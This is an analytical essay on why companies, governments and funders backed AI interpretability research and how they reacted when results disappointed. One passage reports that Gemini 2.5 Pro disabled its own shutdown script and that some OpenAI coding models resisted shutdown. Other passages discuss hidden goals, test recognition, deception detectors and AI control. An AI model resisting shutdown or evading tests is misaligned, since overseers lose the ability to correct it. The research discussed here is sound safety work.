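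The date also fits the strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful development is possible and the others have to match it. A public target gives Google DeepMind and OpenAI something to beat. Amodei defended the strategy again in October 2026 in a reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse and support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. He added that the strategy is "hugely more effective" if the company pursuing it is at the frontier.

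If Anthropic has to stay at the frontier for its strategy to work, it has to keep building more powerful models whether or not interpretability is ready. This raises the suspicion that its leaders can also use a date to reassure anxious people that a solution is coming and nobody needs to stop. Amodei's 2025 essay is partly open to this reading. It begins by claiming that AI progress can't be stopped, only steered, and it sets no consequence for missing the goal. Anthropic did not commit to holding back a model in 2027 if the tools weren't good enough.

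In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's public roadmap contains goals rather than commitments, and that the company decides for itself what counts as a good argument for releasing a model. The third version of the policy also dropped earlier unilateral promises to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. It may have been, but it removed the promises that would have made a failure of interpretability have some effect on what Anthropic built.

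Other critics doubt that any company's word is enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make the kind of structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. The 2027 goal, as Amodei worded it, is a fair example. Benton (2026) thinks, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would harm it too much. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei warns about and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can sincerely believe in a deadline and still work under pressures that make it easy to let the deadline pass.

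In September 2026, with the deadline approaching, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. This is the best evidence against the cynical reading, because someone who had set the date only to keep development going would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown at that point. He had evidently stopped believing that progress could be steered but not slowed. The 2027 goal is still not a commitment, though, because it has no agreed test, outside judge or penalty.

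Anthropic could supply the first two without much trouble. METR or another evaluator could plant the faults, keep the answers secret and publish the detection and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault. The penalty is harder because Anthropic would have to say in advance whether it would release its next model if the auditors found 80 faults in 100 but only one hidden goal in ten.

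## Why governments endorsed interpretability

Governments wanted explainable AI systems years before Anthropic set a target date for its interpretability tools. They mostly wanted explanations for the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions, and those people rarely need to know whether the system has a hidden goal.

### Explanations for users and applicants

In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA invited proposals for a programme called Explainable AI, and the research began the following year. DARPA had in mind intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to pass on images their software flags, and operators of autonomous vehicles, who have to know when to rely on them. It wanted models that could explain their outputs to these users without becoming much less accurate.

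Legislators wanted people to get explanations for decisions that affected them. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions.

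A lender can often meet such a demand without looking inside its model. Suppose it approves anyone who scores at least 640 on this invented formula, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 scores 610 and fails, but would have passed with a debt of 20. The lender can truthfully say that the debt was too high. Even if a neural network made the decision and nobody knew its formula, the lender could learn this by changing the debt and running the network again.

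An explanation like this covers one decision and doesn't show whether the model would decide the same way when nobody was checking. A model that behaved well only during tests could have a good explanation for every decision it made in them. Auditors looking for hidden goals therefore need something that neither DARPA's first programme nor these laws were designed to provide.

### The defence argument in the AI Action Plan

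The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), covers interpretability together with control and robustness and justifies all three on defence grounds. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which can make its behaviour hard to predict. Unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or in other work "where lives are at stake". The White House expected breakthroughs to let the United States use AI more fully in national security. The passage does not mention models that deceive their developers.

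The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people must be able to explain a model's outputs to predict its behavior. If a model handles 10,000 realistic cases without a failure, its users can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such cases, even if nobody can explain any of its outputs. But that figure applies only to cases like those tested, and an enemy will try to create situations that nobody tested. The White House therefore had a better argument for interpretability in war than it would have had for most office work.

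It recommended that DARPA lead a technology programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI companies on testing. It also recommended that the next national plan for AI research prioritise the three subjects, and that several departments organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

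All three actions assign work to government agencies, and none requires a company to explain a model or delay its release. This probably made interpretability easy to include in a plan that opens by promising to remove "red tape" and recommends limiting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. Amodei had also proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, and that would have been harder to include. At IAPS, the think tank for which Delaney and colleagues had counted company papers, Delaney found the plan relatively light on transparency from American developers.

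The endorsement had little force. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* noted that the plan only recommends actions and is not an executive order. The White House issued three executive orders that day, but they dealt with political neutrality in AI that the government buys, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres. Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the orders covered only the parts of the plan that promote AI development. She warned that agencies facing budget and staff cuts would have to make trade-offs.

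Other recommendations had specific funding amounts within six months. In January 2026 the House Science Committee listed up to $100 million from the NSF for remotely operated laboratories and $75 million for open AI models for science, with another $77 million from Nvidia for the models, but it gave no figure for interpretability.

### The case for national leadership

People who wanted more interpretability research also argued that it would strengthen the country. The memo for the Federation of American Scientists came out of a fellowship in AI safety policy, but it opens with the adoption of AI, citing a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI that leaders will not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress will not fund them.

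The fellow then says the government faces a dilemma, because AI companies expect to need five to ten years to understand their models reliably, while some experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. In the years between, the government would have to either use powerful systems it doesn't understand or slow down and fall behind. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe could agree with this and still prefer to slow down. The memo presents slowing down as a loss to avoid, which makes the argument more attractive to a government that wants to win the AI race.

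The uses the memo proposes are also practical. Interpretability might help developers correct a model's outdated facts, make it forget secrets it has memorised, and block jailbreaks. The memo mentions scheming only briefly, in a list of other possible problems. It openly calls interpretability a subfield of AI safety, but a reader could accept its case without believing that a model might ever pursue a goal of its own.

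One proposal shows how hard it would be to turn the endorsement into a rule. The memo wants agencies to count their poor understanding of a model as part of its cost when they choose what to buy. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million, and a serious failure would cost $40 million. If the agency puts the chance of failure at 5% for the opaque system and 2% for the other, the totals are

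10 + 0.05 × 40 = $12.0 million and 11 + 0.02 × 40 = $11.8 million

and the interpretable system wins. If the agency lowers the first estimate to 4%, the opaque system costs $11.6 million and wins instead. Nobody can yet estimate these chances to within one percentage point, and the fellow accepts that even ranking systems by how interpretable they are is currently difficult.

Wider adoption could also cancel out the gain in safety. If interpretability cuts a system's failure rate from 2% to 1%, but officers trust it enough to use it on 300 missions instead of 100, the expected number of failures rises from two to three. The army may still be better off because it completes far more missions, but a funder who wanted fewer failures would not get them.

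### Five challenges called interpretability

In June 2026 DARPA, the NSF and CAISI set out AI Forge, the programme that the Action Plan had recommended. They had held a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for university researchers, lists the 15 research challenges that came out of the workshop, five each for interpretability, control and robustness.

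Under interpretability, DARPA wants tools that help military staff understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and oversee it. It calls this "operational interpretability". The five challenges differ in how much they depend on looking inside a model:

| Challenge | Does it require the model's internals? |
|---|---|
| Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they behave under stress | Yes |
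| Trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions | No, researchers must work without them |
| Automate explanations for different users, and verify them | Not necessarily |
| Trace why an AI agent took a series of actions | Partly |
| Evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery, even where they surpass human experts | No |

Only the challenge about internal mechanisms clearly matches what Olah and Anthropic mean by interpretability. The challenge about scientific discovery is mostly about how to check proofs, experiments and judgments, so it is closer to scalable oversight.

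DARPA put much of the worry about hidden goals under the heading of control rather than interpretability. One control challenge is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, since an agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's intentions. Another is to design tests for deception that still work when a model learns to recognise a test. Under the same heading, researchers can also propose steering a model through its activations, which is a standard interpretability technique. A team looking for hidden goals might therefore apply for control funding, and a team that never examines a model's internals could win interpretability funding. Adding up AI Forge's spending by label will therefore give misleading totals for both fields.

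The programme has already changed how it groups its challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the site of the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists nine challenges in four groups for the second round of applications. The interpretability group has two, predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from 33% to 22%, partly because evaluating AI-produced science, whose place in the group was the most doubtful, moved to a new group called assurance.

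Safety researchers and military officials can want the same work, because both would like to know which mechanism caused an AI system's decision. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared a call for universities with the alignment community, describing it as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

A military officer and a safety researcher may both support an interpretability tool but disagree about how to respond to its findings. If the tool shows that a model misidentifies vehicles because it relies on their shadows, the officer can stop using the model on cloudy days, and both are satisfied. But if the tool gives weak evidence that a model has a hidden goal, and the model has performed well on every mission, the researcher may want to withdraw it while the officer sees no reason to.

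DARPA's case for public money also fits interpretability less well than it fits some of the other subjects. The guide describes the challenges as underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. That may be true of tools for military users, but interpretability in general has commercial uses, and Anthropic and Goodfire already employ many of the field's researchers. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the Action Plan's support for interpretability but wanted the new programme to include subjects that industry neglects more, such as how multiple AI systems interact.

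### What governments have spent

AI Forge's public documents give the size of single projects but no total budget. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information from universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, which includes salaries and overheads but not computing.

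Six awards at that cap would cost $9 million. If that money were split evenly among the 15 original challenges, about $3 million would go to interpretability, including $600,000 for the one challenge that clearly requires a model's internals. The NSF awarded the same total, $9 million, for the platform at Northeastern University, all of it for studying models' internals. That award came in 2024, a year before the Action Plan, so the plan's endorsement did not lead to the clearest federal spending on interpretability.

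The first round of applications had closed by late August 2026, when GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. It later listed the second-round challenges on its site and promised a new schedule on 23 October, but named no winning teams. This is not unusually slow for a programme that launched in the summer, but so far AI Forge shows more about what the government wants than about what it has paid for.

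Universities were interested. Nearly 130 responded to DARPA, which asked each of them to rank interpretability, control and robustness by how much it wanted to work on them. If DARPA published those rankings, they would be good evidence of whether academics prefer interpretability.

The terms of the awards only partly fit the leadership argument. Each project's leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, which helps train people who are likely to stay in the country. But DARPA wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so foreign companies and armies could use them too. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA also offers AI companies more credibility in national security and a chance to help shape how future systems are verified, and companies could gain both even if the research made no one safer.

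CAISI, one of the three agencies behind the programme, has other priorities. Its list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, includes evaluations, security guidelines and voluntary agreements with companies, but not interpretability.

In the spending law for 2024, Congress also encouraged the NSF to focus on transparency, interpretability and explainability but set no specific amount for AI, according to a university briefing on federal AI funding (Rutgers, 2025).

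International endorsements can commit governments to even less. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that include "transparency and explainability", and 42 governments signed up to them. The principles are not binding and did not require signatories to fund research. The part on transparency and explainability also concerns what people affected by an AI system should be able to learn about it, so it is closer to the lending laws than to the search for hidden goals.

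The United Kingdom has made a more definite commitment, because its AI Security Institute employs people to do the work. The institute's model transparency team ran the auditing game on models that hide their abilities, and the institute paid for Cundy and Gleave's experiments on lie detectors. Some of the work it funded produced results unfavorable to interpretability. The British government's reason is also closer to Olah's, since the team wanted to find out whether a model was deceiving its evaluators.

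## How backers responded when results disappointed

Disappointing results are the best chance to see why a backer supported interpretability. A backer that wanted to reduce risk should move its effort elsewhere when the research looks less likely to do that, while one that wanted papers, recruits or a product can keep supporting the same work and find a new reason for it. A backer's response is only a clue to its motive, because it might also drop a subject that has gone out of fashion, or continue because the research deserves patience. Most of the public decisions also came from research teams, whose funders and employers have said much less.

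### Redwood Research and the words "is" and "was"

Redwood Research lost faith in interpretability around the time it was teaching it to newcomers in its REMIX programme. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace the change to late 2022, when Redwood had developed a way to score explanations. Suppose researchers think one part of a network responds only to whether a sentence is a question. They can replace that part's activations on one question with its activations on another, and if they are right, the model should predict text as well as before. Redwood applied the method to explanations that people had proposed over the years, and most scored poorly.

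Ryan Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behaviour because it matters a lot to how well a model predicts text, whereas most researchers picked behaviours that looked easy to explain. He found many overlapping rules, some of which corrected for others, and saw no way to reproduce the result except by training another model. He never published most of this work.

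During a week's break in REMIX, Buck Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom, wondering whether interpretability research deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and a colleague then went through the problems that seemed to require looking inside a model. For many of these problems, they found an easier method that did not require an explanation people could understand. In early 2023 they looked for tasks where studying a model's internals should help, but simple methods were better at detecting backdoors, hidden triggers for misbehaviour. Later that year Redwood turned to AI control.

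This is the clearest case of a backer following the evidence. Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave this account years later, when they had another research programme to promote, but they had given similar reasons at the time. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue with Neel Nanda from December 2023, the sceptics asked how much of a model's performance survives when researchers replace its parts with their explanations. By that measure, even the small GPT-2 achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because most of the score comes from basics such as grammar. The sceptics estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text only about as well as GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% could therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than older models.

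Nanda's best example, an account of a single attention head, captured 77% of the head's behaviour, or 30–40% in a more specific version. He thought that understanding the important part of a behaviour could be enough, and said he would be notably less optimistic if the field needed 99%. He and the sceptics agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for practical tasks. They disagreed about how good it had to become, but even the sceptics considered it a reasonable bet for some resources.

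In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie guessed, roughly correctly, that Redwood stopped its interpretability work because people can usually reach the same goal without it. Redwood kept its philanthropic support after leaving the subject, and Coefficient Giving later granted it more than $70 million.

### Conjecture's fear of success

Conjecture, a London AI company, moved away from interpretability for different reasons. Conjecture's *Latest Articles* dates the change to 25 February 2023, when the company announced Cognitive Emulation as its new main safety proposal. The proposal was to build AI systems that reason much as people do.

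Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, explained his doubts about interpretability in a talk at MIT that March. *barriers to mechanistic interpretability for agi safety* summarises two of them. Leahy expected advanced AI to keep learning and to do much of its thinking through its surroundings, so he thought nobody could understand it by studying the network alone. For example, an AI agent might keep its plans in a shared document. He also expected most mechanistic interpretability research to make AI more capable rather than improve oversight.

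Neither doubt depends on bad experimental results. The second would be even stronger if interpretability succeeded, and a company that wanted the research for its commercial value would have seen it as a reason to stay, so convenience is a poor explanation for the exit. But Leahy gave the talk after the announcement, so it is weaker evidence of the reasons for the decision than Redwood's scores are. Conjecture also published another interpretability article in May 2023, which suggests that it wound the work down gradually.

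### Google DeepMind gives up on a favourite tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the unusual step of deciding in advance that failure on a practical task would be a bad sign for sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues then found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders did, and the team lowered the priority of the method in March 2025.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change. Other teams had reported similar disappointments when using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent advantage over simple probes. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they outperformed other methods.

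The team planned instead to compare versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason in writing. It said it might return to autoencoders if someone made real progress on their main faults, and it kept them for exploring mysterious behaviour, where they still seemed useful. The team responded to the evidence by changing its tools within interpretability, a smaller step than Redwood's.

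### How the pragmatic programme works

The same team made the larger change in December 2025, when it gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team had learned so little from improving its autoencoders' scores. The team could make the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, but could not say what the added accuracy would allow anyone to do.

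Its new method has four steps:

1. Choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when people test them.
2. Choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. Here, it could be to suppress test recognition in a model that already shows it. The task is worth using only if success would make the researchers more confident that they were approaching the North Star.
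3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a direction to its activations. Develop something more complex only if these fail, then compare it with them on the same task.
4. Keep checking that the task still reflects the goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly and miss every careful liar.

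Researchers can also start a project out of curiosity and find a proxy task later. In one project, they compared a model trained to reason with the version before that training. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The researchers guessed that the earlier model could already reconsider a mistake but couldn't identify when to do so. To test this, they had the earlier model write the text and used the trained one only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's advantage.

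The third step can lead interpretability researchers to use no interpretability tools. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied. They did not go on to examine its activations. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

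The team no longer calls all of this work mechanistic interpretability. It used to study a model's internals in order to explain behaviour, and now accepts work that either studies internals or explains behaviour. In part, the team is continuing its earlier work with a new justification. It asked how people with interpretability skills could do the most good, which is sensible for researchers who already have those skills but gives a funder little reason to train more of them.

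The team was open about the change, though. It acknowledged that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, and a long-standing critic thanked Nanda because most people change course quietly. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda had already described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Those bets can have the same expected value. For example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit of 10 are both worth 5. A backer could therefore honestly change its reasons without changing its budget.

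The team denied that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google and said it had a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, but critics with no stake in Google, including Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had been recommending a similar approach. Google has not said publicly whether it changed its spending on the team.

### What a metric can miss

The main objection to the programme is that it may reward whatever improves a score and neglect understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), yogesh argued that researchers who use a model's internals take on extra work and then have to compete with methods that don't use them. The projects that survive will be those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain how the model works.

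Suppose a simple prompt prevents 70 of 100 cases of misbehaviour. Project A prevents only 65, but it explains why the model misbehaves and correctly predicts its behaviour in nine of ten new situations. Project B prevents 75, but nobody knows why it works. A backer that looks only at prevention will continue B and end A, although A might be more useful when the next model misbehaves differently.

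In principle, the programme addresses this by accepting a correct, non-obvious prediction as a proxy task, so Project A could pass without beating the prompt, as long as its subject matters for safety. But the team also expects most useful work on today's models to contribute methods rather than understanding, and methods have to beat simpler ones. It wants to judge attempts at full reverse engineering by their results on tasks too. Project A would be allowed to continue, but it would probably struggle to get attention.

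There is some evidence that researchers need more freedom than the four steps suggest. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They looked for uses, such as making the model harder to trick, only after that. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but worries about concentrating on them too early. The Google DeepMind team accepts this for Lindsey's group, which has good judgment and early access to new models, but advises most others to be stricter.

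Yogesh's other example is a tool that describes activations in words, like the translator Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. Such a tool may make up details. It also explains little about the mechanism, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. That is a fair warning against calling the tool an explanation, though it can still supply leads.

### Those who kept the larger goal

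In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the goal of fully understanding models, speaking only for himself. He compared partial methods to looking for a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions all at once. He also expected future AI to differ greatly from today's, so developers who know why a safety method works would have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

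Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks a measure of progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows, so researchers use weaker tests and make them harder over time. The 2022 account of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team does this in new models that it trains to be simple, and it has not yet shown that the method can explain a model people already use.

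One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that anyone who accepts a less detailed understanding is already doing pragmatic interpretability. Another thought the pragmatic and ambitious approaches still had different limits. This commenter argued that developers who keep optimising against a warning signal may teach the model to avoid triggering it, but that they can fix the underlying problem if they understand what causes the warning. The same commenter called the existing ambitious research promising only in the sense that it could produce useful results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

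David Bau, whose group received several of Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants, made a case that depends less on safety and so suits a science agency better than a foundation worried about catastrophe. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argued that AI gives people their first example of rational thought other than their own, and that scientists should study it even without a practical reason. Bau's example was Galileo. The Venetian Senate doubled Galileo's salary after he showed that his telescope could spot distant ships, and he then turned it on the sky. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on a major scientific question and was not idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the article.

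Goodfire also has a business reason to continue its interpretability work. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and its *intentional design* presents interpretability as the key to steering how models learn. A company with that product would want to keep going after one tool disappointed, so its persistence is weak evidence that the work reduces risk.

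### What the funders did

Schmidt Sciences kept the name "interpretability" but asked for something more specific than understanding models. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* invited applications by 26 May for a pilot programme on detecting and mitigating deceptive behaviour in AI models. The programme offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, plus computing resources and help from software engineers. Researchers could work on detecting deception, steering models towards the truth, or applying these methods in practice.

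In 2021, Open Philanthropy sought research aimed at a full understanding of neural networks, while Schmidt Sciences later asked for methods against one known danger. The narrower aim did not have to mean less money, since six Schmidt Sciences awards at the maximum would exceed the $5.5 million total of Open Philanthropy's eight interpretability grants. Because the programme is a pilot, Schmidt Sciences can end it without breaking a promise. The call shows that Schmidt Sciences wanted this kind of work in 2026, but not that it had changed its mind.

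Coefficient Giving's direction is less clear. Its 2025 call still covered many kinds of interpretability but favoured only realistic applications, so its preferences narrowed more than its scope. It published the call shortly before Google DeepMind's post on autoencoders, so it was not reacting to that result. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders who would build institutions around critical AI safety problems "that no one owns". Interpretability does not fit that description well, since several AI companies have teams working on it and OpenAI considered buying an interpretability start-up.

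The foundation's spending on interpretability may have risen even if its share of the total fell. If that share had dropped from 6.5% of $28 million in 2024 to 2% of $150 million in 2025, spending would still have grown from $1.8 million to $3 million. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether the foundation cut its support. The shift towards evaluations in 2024 could also reflect the appeal of evaluations as much as disappointment with interpretability.

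### How long patience is reasonable

A bad result should change a backer's plans more if the backer had expected a good one. Suppose a funder gives a research programme a 20% chance of eventually succeeding, and thinks a programme that will succeed has a 90% chance of showing clear results within two years. If two years pass without any, the chance of success falls to about 2%. If the funder had put the chance of early results at 30% instead of 90%, it would fall only to about 15%, and carrying on would be reasonable. The funder has to estimate the chance of early results at the start, because afterwards it is easy to decide that the work was always going to be slow.

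People who continue with a line of research should also say when its goal has changed. Greenblatt complained that interpretability researchers had once talked about turning whole models into readable code, and had moved to smaller aims without much public discussion. He worried that Anthropic might rely on interpretability for more than it could deliver. Lindsey's 2026 update partly answers the complaint, since it announced such a change openly. Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic continued with interpretability for a more modest reason, and in both cases the evidence supported that reason better than the old one.

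Even a patient funder has to stop eventually. If each two-year period has a 30% chance of producing clear results, five periods in a row without any would cut the original 20% estimate to about 4%.
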